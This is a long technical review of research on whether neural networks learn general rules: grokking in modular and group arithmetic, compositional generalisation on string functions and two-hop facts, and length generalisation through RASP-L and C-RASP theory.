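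Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treat the identity, 0, as special. Accuracy on sums with 0 followed overall accuracy, and no network could reliably work out *g* + 0 when the symbol for *g* was new to it, though that is a harsh test. They also point out that knowing the identity is of limited use, since it determines only 199 of the 10,000 entries in a table for 100 numbers, while knowing that order doesn't matter helps throughout the table.

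A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the even numbers modulo 100. A simple classifier given the networks' internal activity could often tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, and it did better on subgroups than on random sets of the same size. But the results varied a lot between runs. Transformers that took more than 100 epochs to learn the permutation table showed traces of the subgroup, while those that learned it within 20 to 50 epochs showed none.

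All these networks could give each symbol a permanent position on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *In-Context Algebra*. Each of their training sequences lists facts from one or more groups, and they reassign the symbols at random for each sequence. The letter *g* might stand for the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next, so the model has to work out its meaning from the facts in the sequence.

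Suppose a sequence about a group of three symbols, *m*, *k* and *t*, contains *mk* = *m* and *mt* = *k*. The first fact shows that *k* is the identity, because combining *m* with it changes nothing. Together, the two facts show that *mm* is *t*, because combining *m* with different symbols always gives different results, and *mk* and *mt* already equal *m* and *k*.

Todd and colleagues found that their transformers use strategies of this kind. They copy a matching fact from earlier in the sequence, copy it with the two symbols swapped, recognise the identity, and eliminate answers that other facts rule out. Together with a fifth strategy, which chains facts by associativity, these could solve 84.7% of the held-out sequences, within two or three points of the model's accuracy. The model also did well on groups that were not in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on operations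 that need not obey any of these laws. The researchers analysed only one model in detail, though they saw similar results in other runs.

Recognising the identity element, which Kvinge and colleagues could not detect, was one of the clearest mechanisms here. The difference is probably due to the task, since recognising the identity is one of the few quick ways to reach an answer when symbols keep changing their meaning.

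*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how two-layer networks come to represent groups with wave-like solutions. But it assumes that the network trains on the complete table, so it cannot explain success on unseen entries.

### Why the general solution wins late

Theories of grokking have to explain why a network learns a general method after it has fitted its training examples, and why this takes so long.

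Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that two circuits (parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable computation) compete during training. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while the general circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which the memorising circuit needs smaller weights than the general one.

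This theory predicts that a network that has already learned modular addition should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the table. When Varma and colleagues tried this, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. This happened below a critical size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had also predicted. They expected that the two circuits might balance near the critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs did end with middling accuracy on unseen sums, 83% in one example.

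The theory's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, but the division run in the original grokking experiments used none. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that training may favour general circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay speeds this up.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose an explanation of delayed generalisation that doesn't need weight decay. In their account, the network first fits its examples by recombining its initial features, while its internal representations barely change. This stage is called lazy training. The network learns features that suit the task later. A long delay requires initial features that suit the task badly, and enough data to learn the rule eventually but not straight away. *Statistical Vignettes on the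 Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) has since proved, for a simplified model, that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects lazy training with the explanation based on weight decay. In its analysis, the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards one with smaller weights.

Although networks can grok without weight decay, those of Nanda and colleagues failed to do so without it or some similar constraint. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. But computers round numbers, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic 1 + 0.00000001 comes out as 1. When the scores grow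 large enough, this rounding makes the loss exactly zero, and learning stops.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights were growing. In another experiment, they removed the part of each training update that only scales up the scores, and the networks learned the rule without the usual long delay.

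The growing weights don't fit well with the idea that a network groks when its weights shrink to some critical size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) described the causal role of weight size as unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested that role directly by holding the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. The networks grokked across a range of sizes, but according to their fitted formula, increasing the size by 10% roughly doubled the delay before grokking. So weight size affected when grokking happened more than whether it did. The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales activity inside the network and so makes the size of the weights matter less.

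Network size also affects whether a model learns the rule or memorises first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorising sped up more. Small networks therefore learned the rule first and showed no delay, even when they had the capacity to store all their training examples. Song and Ye predicted from these timings that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of the ten seeds.

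These theories conflict less than they seem to, because they all describe a quick solution that fits the examples, a slower one that generalises, and something that keeps changing the network after it has fitted the examples. Weight decay is the best-tested candidate for what keeps changing the network, but it needs careful tuning. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that both too little and too much weight decay prevented grokking. It also found that the results depended heavily on chance. Of five networks that differed only in their seed, four grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth still hadn't after 400,000 steps.

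### Grokking in language-model pre-training

Small transformers that learn to link two facts can also grok. It is harder to say what grokking would mean for a large language model, because pre-training usually goes through its data about once and the data follow no single rule. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in ten training snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each snapshot and tested it on mathematics, code, and general and specialist knowledge.

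They found that the model grokked different groups of texts at different times. The loss on each group fell first, and accuracy on the test questions most similar to that group improved later. The delay was longer for texts that the model had taken longer to memorise. The model's internal activity kept changing after the loss had settled. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the routes for different texts became more alike, which suggests that the model was handling them in more general ways.

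This is a much looser sense of grokking. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it, so some "memorised" texts are ones it could already predict. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's results show a jump by construction. The evidence for a delay therefore depends on how well they matched texts to questions. Their results make it plausible that abilities keep developing after the training loss levels off, but don't show a large model replacing memorised answers with a rule.

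### What "learned the rule" can mean

In the weaker sense, a network has learned a rule if it gives the right answers on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers can settle this for a finite table by testing every entry, and Clock and Pizza networks both pass. Most tasks have too many inputs to test them all, and a good score on a sample can mislead, as it did when BERT was trained on the logic puzzles about Alice.

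The stronger sense also requires researchers to identify the mechanism that produces the answers and show that it carries out the rule. This can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in accuracy, such as a Pizza network's lower confidence about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. But it takes a lot of work even for a tiny network, and the explanation is usually incomplete. The history of research on multiplication also shows that failing to find a neat mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one.

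Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have both kinds of evidence. Even there, the claim that the network has learned the rule applies only to the 113 numbers it has symbols for. The claim also applies only to the network in its current state, because further training on too few examples can make it go back to memorising.

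## Can models combine learned rules in new ways?

A model that has learned two rules may still fail on a problem that needs both, as Lake and Baroni's network did on some commands. In later experiments, transformers succeeded almost perfectly on some tasks and failed completely on others that look much alike. Their success depended mostly on which combinations the training data contained and whether the model wrote out its intermediate steps.

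### Chains of string functions

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply a chain of five functions to a string of six symbols, drawn from a set of ten. In the main experiments every function was a substitution, which replaces each symbol according to a fixed table, for example every 4 with a 7 and every 7 with a 0. Each place in the chain had four functions of its own and could also hold a shared function that changes nothing, giving 21 functions and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The model received labels for the five functions, then the string, and wrote out the new string after every step.

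The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples, all drawn from a small number of chains, and tested it on all 3,125. They scored the share of symbols in the final string that were right, so guessing gives 10%. The scores in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* depended heavily on the training mixture:

| Chains in the training data | Accuracy over all 3,125 chains |
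|---|---|
| The 21 functions, each on its own | 14% |
| The 21 functions and 5 random chains | 76% |
| The 21 functions and 10 random chains | 93% |
| 25 random chains | 75% |
| 50 random chains | 98% |
| 100 random chains | 100% |

Training on the functions one at a time barely helped the model combine them. Training on a few chains of functions helped a lot, and 100 chains were enough for the model to handle the other 3,025. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, failed on the same data, so the network's design also mattered.

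In all these training sets, however, each function appeared only in its usual place in the chain. A model trained on the 21 single functions and 10 ordinary chains had 88% accuracy on full chains of five in the usual order, but only 10% when even one function was moved. So the model had not learned to use each function wherever it appeared. Adding 100 chains with displaced functions to the training data raised accuracy to 68% when one function was out of place and 48% when all five were, but lowered it to 74% on chains in the usual order.

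The model showed no sign of combining substitutions in new ways unless it wrote out the intermediate strings. When it had to give the final string immediately, it scored 66% after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains. A model that had memorised those 2,000 chains and guessed on the rest would score about 68%. The same calculation also comes close to the observed scores after training on 500 and 1,000 chains.

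Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed order of a transformer's layers. To apply function F and then G in a single pass, the network needs F in one layer and G in a later one. To also apply G and then F, it needs a second copy of F in a layer after G. If the network outputs the intermediate string, that string becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers again, so one copy of each function is enough. A transformer with a single layer could learn this step-by-step version. Its attention selected the label of the current function and the string to apply it to, and the rest of the layer did the substitution.

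Immediate answers did work when each chain joined one of 25 substitutions to one of 25 reorderings of the string. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs gave 99% accuracy over all 625. The researchers suggest that this was easier because a substitution changes the symbols and a reordering changes only their positions, so the two don't interfere.

### The DataAlchemy experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, drew a far more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. Their generator, DataAlchemy, builds problems from two functions on short strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so MATH becomes ZNGU. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so MATH becomes ATHM. Each problem gives the model a string and two labels naming the functions to apply, in order. The model has to write the result of the first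 function and then the final answer. For MATH with "rotate, shift", these are ZNGU and NGUZ.

The researchers trained models from scratch under four conditions and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer matched exactly.

| Condition | Example of training chains | Example of test chain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% |
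| New composition | Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| Partly out-of-distribution | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% |
| Fully out-of-distribution | Rotate, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% |

The new-composition result is the most striking, because the model had practised both functions. When Zhao and colleagues withheld "rotate, rotate" or "shift, shift" from training, the model always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong. Given MATH and "rotate, rotate", the model would correctly write ZNGU, then shift it to get NGUZ instead of rotating it back to MATH.

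The model got even the 0.01% right by luck. For a string such as ANAN, rotating and shifting both give NANA, so a model that picks the wrong function still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property. Zhao and colleagues report that the correct answers disappeared when they removed such strings.

Another experiment found the opposite mismatch, with models trained only on "rotate, shift" and tested on "shift, rotate" getting every answer right but every written step wrong. These two functions give the same result in either order, so a model could repeat the only procedure it knew and still produce the correct string. Scoring only the answers would have made the models appear to generalise perfectly.

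To rule out this kind of luck, the researchers added a function that reverses the string, because shifting and then reversing gives a different result from reversing and then shifting. Models trained on one order now scored 0% on the other, on both steps and answers. Models trained on three of the four pairs of shift and reverse got 7% or 9% of the solutions to the fourth fully right, depending on which pair was missing.

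The researchers fixed the failures by fine-tuning a model on data that included the missing kind of chain. The model learned quickly even when these examples made up only about 0.015% of the data.

The pattern was the same across models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and it also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy problems. Both pretrained models scored 100% in-distribution. On new compositions, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct solved 0.01%. Both scored 0% in the two harder conditions.

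### Is chain of thought a "mirage"?

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the claim that writing out steps does not guarantee a model will combine familiar functions correctly. They drew a stronger conclusion, that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution and that models reproduce patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. There are several reasons to doubt this stronger conclusion.

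The main problem is that two functions provide very little evidence of a general rule. Suppose the missing pair is "rotate, rotate". The training data then contain "rotate, shift", "shift, rotate" and "shift, shift", so every chain that starts with rotate continues with shift. A model can get the chains that start with rotate right by learning "after rotating, always shift" and ignoring the second label. A similar shortcut exists whichever pair is missing, because only one other pair starts with the same function. The models made the mistake that this shortcut predicts.

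The intended rule fits the data too, and most people would probably prefer it, since the second label clearly matters in chains that start with shift. So the experiment reveals something about how transformers generalise from sparse evidence, but it can't show that they would do the same after seeing rotate followed by ten different functions. The experiments with the reversal didn't settle this, because each still used only two functions. Ramesh and colleagues' models also failed when they had seen no real combinations, but did well after seeing as few as ten. In the experiments on binary numbers described earlier, which used longer chains, models were far from mastering missing pairs of operations but scored well above zero.

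The two 0% conditions are even less informative. A model trained from scratch on "rotate, rotate" was never shown the label for shift and has no way to learn what it means, and a person in the same position would also fail.

The rapid recovery after fine-tuning can also be interpreted in two ways. Zhao and colleagues see fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But if a model sees a few examples of a chain and then solves it for strings it hasn't practised, it must have learned something general about the chain. When training had left out a pair of familiar functions, the new examples may only have shown the model which of two rules was meant.

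The fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models don't settle the question either. Each was trained on the same narrow, ambiguous data for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3 million examples in total. The results show that pretraining did not keep these models from learning the shortcut, but they don't show how the models reason on ordinary problems.

Zhao and colleagues also hypothesise that success depends on the gap between training and test data, not on the model's design or size. However, they compared only transformers. Design can matter a great deal, since the LSTMs failed where transformers succeeded on identical data. A better test of the "mirage" would use perhaps 20 functions, which give 400 ordered pairs, and vary how many of those pairs appear in the training data.

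### The error bound

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem that limits how large a model's loss can be on the test problems:

```
test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)
```

Here *B* is the largest possible loss on one example, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the inequality fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no examples in common.

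The theorem doesn't usefully limit the loss in any of the three conditions where the models failed. A test problem with a new pair of labels never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2*B*. The loss can't exceed *B*, so the inequality holds whether a model solves every problem or none. The limit stops being useful once Δ reaches one half. Because the loss is never negative, a more careful proof could replace 2*B*Δ with *B*Δ, but that still gives no information when Δ is 1. An upper limit on loss also can't show that a model has to fail.

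The proof also has a gap. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The proof applies the inequality to the model's losses on its own training examples. This would be valid if the model had been chosen before the examples were drawn, but training adjusts the weights to fit those examples. A model that has only memorised them will have a low training loss, however badly it performs on other examples.

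The division run in the original grokking experiments shows how large the theorem's error is. Its network trained on about 4,700 equations, half of the table. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the training and test distributions are both the whole table, then Δ is 0. The theorem would imply, with 95% confidence, that the error rate over the whole table was at most 1.8 percentage points above the training error. In fact, the network fitted its training equations long before it could answer most of the others. To repair the theorem, the researchers could measure the loss on fresh examples from the training distribution, or add a term that reflects how many different functions the network could have learned.

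According to a second theorem in the same work, success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. But the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Neither theorem strengthens the experimental evidence.

### Combining stored facts

In the string tasks, the prompt supplied the string and named the functions. Models also need to combine facts stored in their weights. Suppose a model has learned that Dora's husband is Emil and that Emil was born in 1964. Researchers call "When was Dora's husband born?" a two-hop question, and Emil is the bridge between the two facts. A model that writes "Emil" first then only has to recall his birth year, so the difficult case is when the model must answer immediately.

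Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with a random network of 40,000 invented facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities, using 200 types of relation. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all the facts individually and on many two-hop questions, which combine two facts. They built these questions from only 95% of the facts. The model therefore learned the other 5% individually, but none of its training questions combined them.

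The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it could answer at most 9.2% of new questions about facts it had already combined in other ways. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of these correctly, which is another case of grokking. It scored zero on questions built from the set-aside facts, even after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the researchers identified which entity the network's internal states represented at each layer, then replaced individual states with ones from other questions to see which affected the answer. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the bridge, Emil. The upper layers then look up Emil's year of birth. The network therefore needs a second copy of many facts in its upper layers. Storing that copy reduces the training loss only if the fact is the second hop of some training question, which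 the set-aside facts never are. On the questions it got wrong, the network still found the correct bridge, but its upper layers had nothing stored about it.

Ramesh and colleagues described the same difficulty for immediate answers, with functions instead of facts. Wang and colleagues supported this explanation with a task that doesn't require a second copy of the facts. The task was to say which of two entities had the higher value of an attribute such as age. A network can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, then compare them. After grokking, the same kind of transformer answered these questions correctly even for facts it had never used in a comparison.

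Their work also refines the theory that grokking depends on a critical dataset size. Adding more facts did not change how the model generalised if the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts stayed the same, but raising that ratio made it generalise sooner. This fits the idea that training favours the circuit that has to store less. At a ratio of 7.2 questions for each fact that the model could combine, a network that memorised everything would have to store about 314,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of 40,000 facts.

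### Presenting the facts differently

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) closed the gap without changing the network or adding two-hop questions about the set-aside facts. They worked mainly with a smaller graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, with 20 facts per entity. Training questions could use only 95% of its 4,000 facts.

The network's method depends on where each word appears in the input. In the question "Dora, husband, born", the network works out at the second position that Dora's husband is Emil, and reads "born" at the third. But when it learns the fact "Emil, born, 1964", Emil is at the first position and "born" at the second. Venuto and Venuto therefore showed the network every fact again with a meaningless placeholder in front, which puts Emil second and "born" third. These extra examples add no new facts, but they give the network practice at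 retrieving each fact from the positions used in a two-hop question.

After a long delay, the network reached full accuracy on two-hop questions about the set-aside facts. Without the extra examples, its accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

- When only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format, the network failed on questions about them. It had to see the ordinary facts in that format too.
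- When all the ordinary facts but only some of the set-aside ones appeared in it, the network succeeded on only part of the set-aside questions.
- When the training data contained no two-hop questions at all, the network failed on every kind of two-hop question, including those about ordinary facts.

The first result is the most informative because it rules out the simplest explanation, that a fact only has to appear in the right positions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ordinary facts link the new format to the two-hop questions. These facts appear in both, so the network may learn to process both in the same way, which would help it answer two-hop questions about the set-aside facts. This is plausible, but their experiments measured accuracy and did not trace the circuit to confirm it.

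The result was also weaker on a larger graph with the 2,000 entities and 200 relations that Wang and colleagues used. Accuracy on the set-aside facts had begun to rise but was still incomplete when training stopped. Showing only some of the set-aside facts in the new format had partly worked on the small graph but did not work at all on the large one. The researchers think the full method might have worked with longer training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

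### Running the same layers again

If the problem is that upper layers can't use what lower layers have stored, another remedy is to share weights between them. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the top four layers of their network identical to the bottom four. The network then learned to combine the set-aside facts, though much later than it learned to combine the others.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, developed the idea with a recurrent-depth transformer, which sends its input through the same layers several times. They used four layers and a graph of the same size, again with 5% of the facts set aside. With one pass through the layers, equivalent to an ordinary four-layer transformer, the network failed completely on questions about those facts. With two passes, it learned to answer them after about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the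 training data). With four passes, it needed only about 2,000 epochs and less computing time overall.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers used twice, but it answered none of the set-aside questions correctly. It found the bridge but failed at the second lookup, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. The advantage therefore came from reusing the layers rather than from the extra computation.

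The looped networks learned in three stages. They first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about ordinary facts. They began to combine the set-aside facts only when they were almost perfect at answering those new questions.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives some reason for caution about networks that share weights in this way. It reports that grokking and the two-step circuit can each occur without the other, and that even a network with both may not handle new facts as well as expected.

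### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, proposed a simpler change to the training data. Emil appears as the output of one fact and as an input to another, and nothing in training requires the network to treat the two as the same. The researchers checked this by replacing Emil in "Emil, born" with the internal state that the network produced after "Dora, husband", and the network could not produce the right answer. So they added examples in which the input is Emil and the correct output is also Emil, which they call an identity bridge.

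With these examples, the networks answered two-hop questions after training on single facts alone. Accuracy was close to 100% in the simplest setting, which had one type of relation for the first hop. It fell steadily as the researchers increased the number of types to nine. This happened in networks built like GPT-2, LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma.

Lin and colleagues explain both the success and the decline with a simplified one-layer network in which each input symbol adds a fixed score to every possible output. They prove that in the simplest setting, and under some technical assumptions, this network gets every two-hop question right with the identity bridge and every one wrong without it. The network gets the right answers without reasoning in two steps. Training makes the symbol for Dora add a high score directly to 1964, and the symbol for "born" raises the scores of all the years, so 1964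 gets the highest total.

This shortcut works when Dora is linked to only one year. If she also has a boss, a doctor and a landlord, her symbol raises the scores of several years at once. The symbol for "boss" adds the same scores whoever the question is about, so it can't reliably pick out the year for Dora's boss. The performance of full transformers declined in much the same way as that of the simplified network, which suggests they relied on a similar shortcut. Lin and colleagues also saw signs of it in pretrained language models that they had fine-tuned on single facts. For questions the models had learned to answer, the correct city became more likely even when the prompt left out the middle relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of".

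Training with smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those networks, the internal state after "Dora, husband" also moved closer to the state for Emil, so they may have been learning something nearer to a real two-step method.

Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on their own graph, without training on any two-hop questions, and the model scored zero on all two-hop questions. They describe this as an adaptation, not an exact replication. Their graph had 20 relation types that could occur at either hop, while Lin and colleagues used at most nine for the first hop and one for the second. Still, one would expect this failure if the identity bridge mainly creates direct links between subjects and answers.

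Looping the layers and repeating the facts in new positions both address the problem Wang and colleagues identified. A looped network can use one store of facts for both lookups, while repeating the facts appears to make an ordinary network store the facts it needs where the second lookup can use them. Venuto and Venuto take their result as evidence that the gap is not a fundamental limit of the architecture, and that seems right for two hops on a small graph. But they tested only two hops, and a three-hop question might need every fact to be available at a third stage as well. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks followed longer chains than they had trained on when given more passes, although too many passes made their answers worse.

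## Do rules learned on short problems hold on longer ones?

Following a chain of three facts takes the same rule as following a chain of two, applied once more. Many tasks work like this. Adding two 50-digit numbers takes the same rule as adding two 5-digit numbers, with more columns and sometimes longer carries. Longer problems are therefore a natural test of what a model has learned, because they add steps without changing the rule, and a program can still supply the right answers. Researchers call success on this test length generalisation.

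Training a bigger model or adding more examples of the same length often doesn't help with longer problems. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues on models with 50 million to 3 billion weights. After training on 15-digit sums, none of the models could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit sums led to some success at 60 digits, but past a certain point extra examples made little difference.

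### The RASP-L conjecture

On other tasks, transformers succeed on inputs far longer than those they were trained on, with no special help. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks these are. A trained transformer applies the same weights to an input of any length, so its weights are a bit like a program. If it learns the right program from short examples, it will handle long inputs too. The researchers conjectured that transformers tend to learn programs that are simple to write using a transformer's own operations.

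They made "simple" more precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can change the symbol at every position separately, or it can let each position collect information from earlier positions that meet some condition, as attention does. The language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, so it has no direct way to find the middle of its input.

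According to the conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training lengths will probably extend the task to longer inputs if:

- a single transformer could do the task at every length;
- a short RASP-L program expresses it;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets all three conditions. The model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. This program does it:

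```
find the latest start marker and read the next two numbers as a and b
let x be the latest symbol
if x is the separator after the prompt, write a
if x equals b, stop
otherwise, write x + 1
```

The rule for counting is the same however long the list is. Models trained on lists of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on lists of up to 150, the longest that Zhou and colleagues tested. The training lists could start or end anywhere from 0 to 155, so the models had already seen, for example, that 120 follows 119. The test was whether they would keep counting past 60 numbers. When every training list had the same length, the models didn't generalize to longer lists at all, presumably because a program that always stops after a fixed number of symbols fits such data equally well.

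This result seems to conflict with *Attend or Perish*, in which a model trained from scratch could not count past its training lengths. The results probably differ because the two experiments wrote numbers differently. Zhou and colleagues gave each number its own symbol, while the model in *Attend or Perish* wrote numbers digit by digit, so getting from 239 to 240 required a carry. RASP-L's library deliberately omits a function for reading a row of digits as a number, because it isn't clear that a transformer can do this with one method for all lengths.

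Parity, the task of saying whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, doesn't fit the conjecture's conditions. A RASP-L program can't keep a running tally, because that takes one step per symbol and the language has no loops. It could add up the whole row at once and check whether the total is even, but a transformer can't be expected to do this reliably for totals larger than any in training. On rows five or more symbols longer than the training rows, the models did no better than chance.

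Parity does fit if the model writes out the tally as it goes, because each new symbol then takes only one small step. Zhou and colleagues labelled each position with a letter, so the row 0 0 1 1 0 became a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The model first wrote "+" for even, then the label of each 1 followed by the updated sign, which gives + c − d + for this row.

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
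|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Trained to 60, almost perfect up to 150 |
| Copying a list with no repeats | Yes | Trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copying a list of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Parity, answered at once | No | Chance |
| Parity, with the tally written out | Yes | Trained to 40, perfect at 50 in every run |
| Addition, in the usual format | No | Chance |
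| Addition, last digit first, with position labels | Yes | Trained to more than 40 digits, perfect at 50 in most runs |

In the copying tasks, a change as small as repeating a symbol can matter. To copy "a c d b", a model can find the symbol it has just written in the original list and write the one that follows. In "a a b a", the symbol "a" appears three times, so the model has to keep track of its exact place.

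Addition shows why the variety of the training data matters. Writing the last digit first makes the carry easy, because each step needs only the digits in one column and the result of the previous step. When the digits were in the usual order and had position labels, models could extend addition to longer random sums, but failed when a carry ran through more columns than in any training example. Long carries are rare in random sums. When the researchers generated training data in which carries of every length were equally common, the models extended addition in the usual digit order too.

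The conjecture also predicts that writing out steps can make a model perform worse. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the task of finding the most common symbol in a list. They designed steps that would seem natural to a person but require a more complicated RASP-L program than answering directly. Models that wrote out these steps learned more slowly and gave fewer right answers on longer lists than models that answered directly.

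These interventions are better evidence than the original sorting of tasks into easy and hard, because the researchers changed tasks in ways that the conjecture predicted would help or hurt, and the predictions held. But the conjecture is still imprecise, since "short" has no fixed meaning and someone can fail to find a short program even when one exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture can't predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will generalize, or what variety of data it needs. They also don't claim that trained networks contain anything like the RASP-L program.

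### From a conjecture to a theory

Later work replaced RASP-L with a language precise enough for proofs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether the brackets in a string of any length are balanced. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far must be at least the number of closing ones, and at the end the two counts must be equal.

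Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express. The learner is given the right answer for every input up to half its maximum length, and it chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all, by a particular measure of simplicity. Once the maximum length is large enough, that transformer gives correct answers for inputs up to the full length. Ordinary training uses a sample of inputs and isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution, so the theorem only suggests what real models will do.

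The researchers therefore tested the prediction on 17 sets of strings, each defined by a simple pattern. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols, chose the training settings by performance on strings of up to 100, and then tested the models on strings of 101 to 150. The models handled the longer strings for the 13 patterns that have C-RASP programs, but failed on the other four.

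One of the failures is on a task that looks trivial. Given a string of the letters a, b and e, the model has to tell whether the last letter other than e is b. C-RASP can count how many b's have appeared, but it can't tell which letter came last before a run of e's of any length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this limit to explain why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on flip-flop tasks, where the model has to recall the last bit written to a memory.

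*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete test for whether C-RASP can express a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The test distinguishes cases that earlier theories could not. For instance, transformers differ sharply in how well they generalise to longer strings on two nearly identical patterns, one built from the blocks ab and bbaa and the other from ab and aabb. In experiments on many regular languages, whether C-RASP could express a language predicted how well transformers generalised better than any existing classification did.

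Such a theory can't provide a general rule for how much training length is enough. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, even when we know a maximum size for the right C-RASP program, no procedure can calculate in general how long the training strings must be to guarantee that a learner finds it. This holds even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, the length can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case a learner needs a string that long. These are guarantees for the hardest cases, so they don't contradict the success at counting after training on lists of 60.

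*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) separates the number of training strings from their length. Adding strings gives more reliable information about the task at the lengths they cover, but how far the model can extrapolate depends on the length of the strings. This fits the 2021 addition experiments, in which more data stopped helping but longer sums did help.

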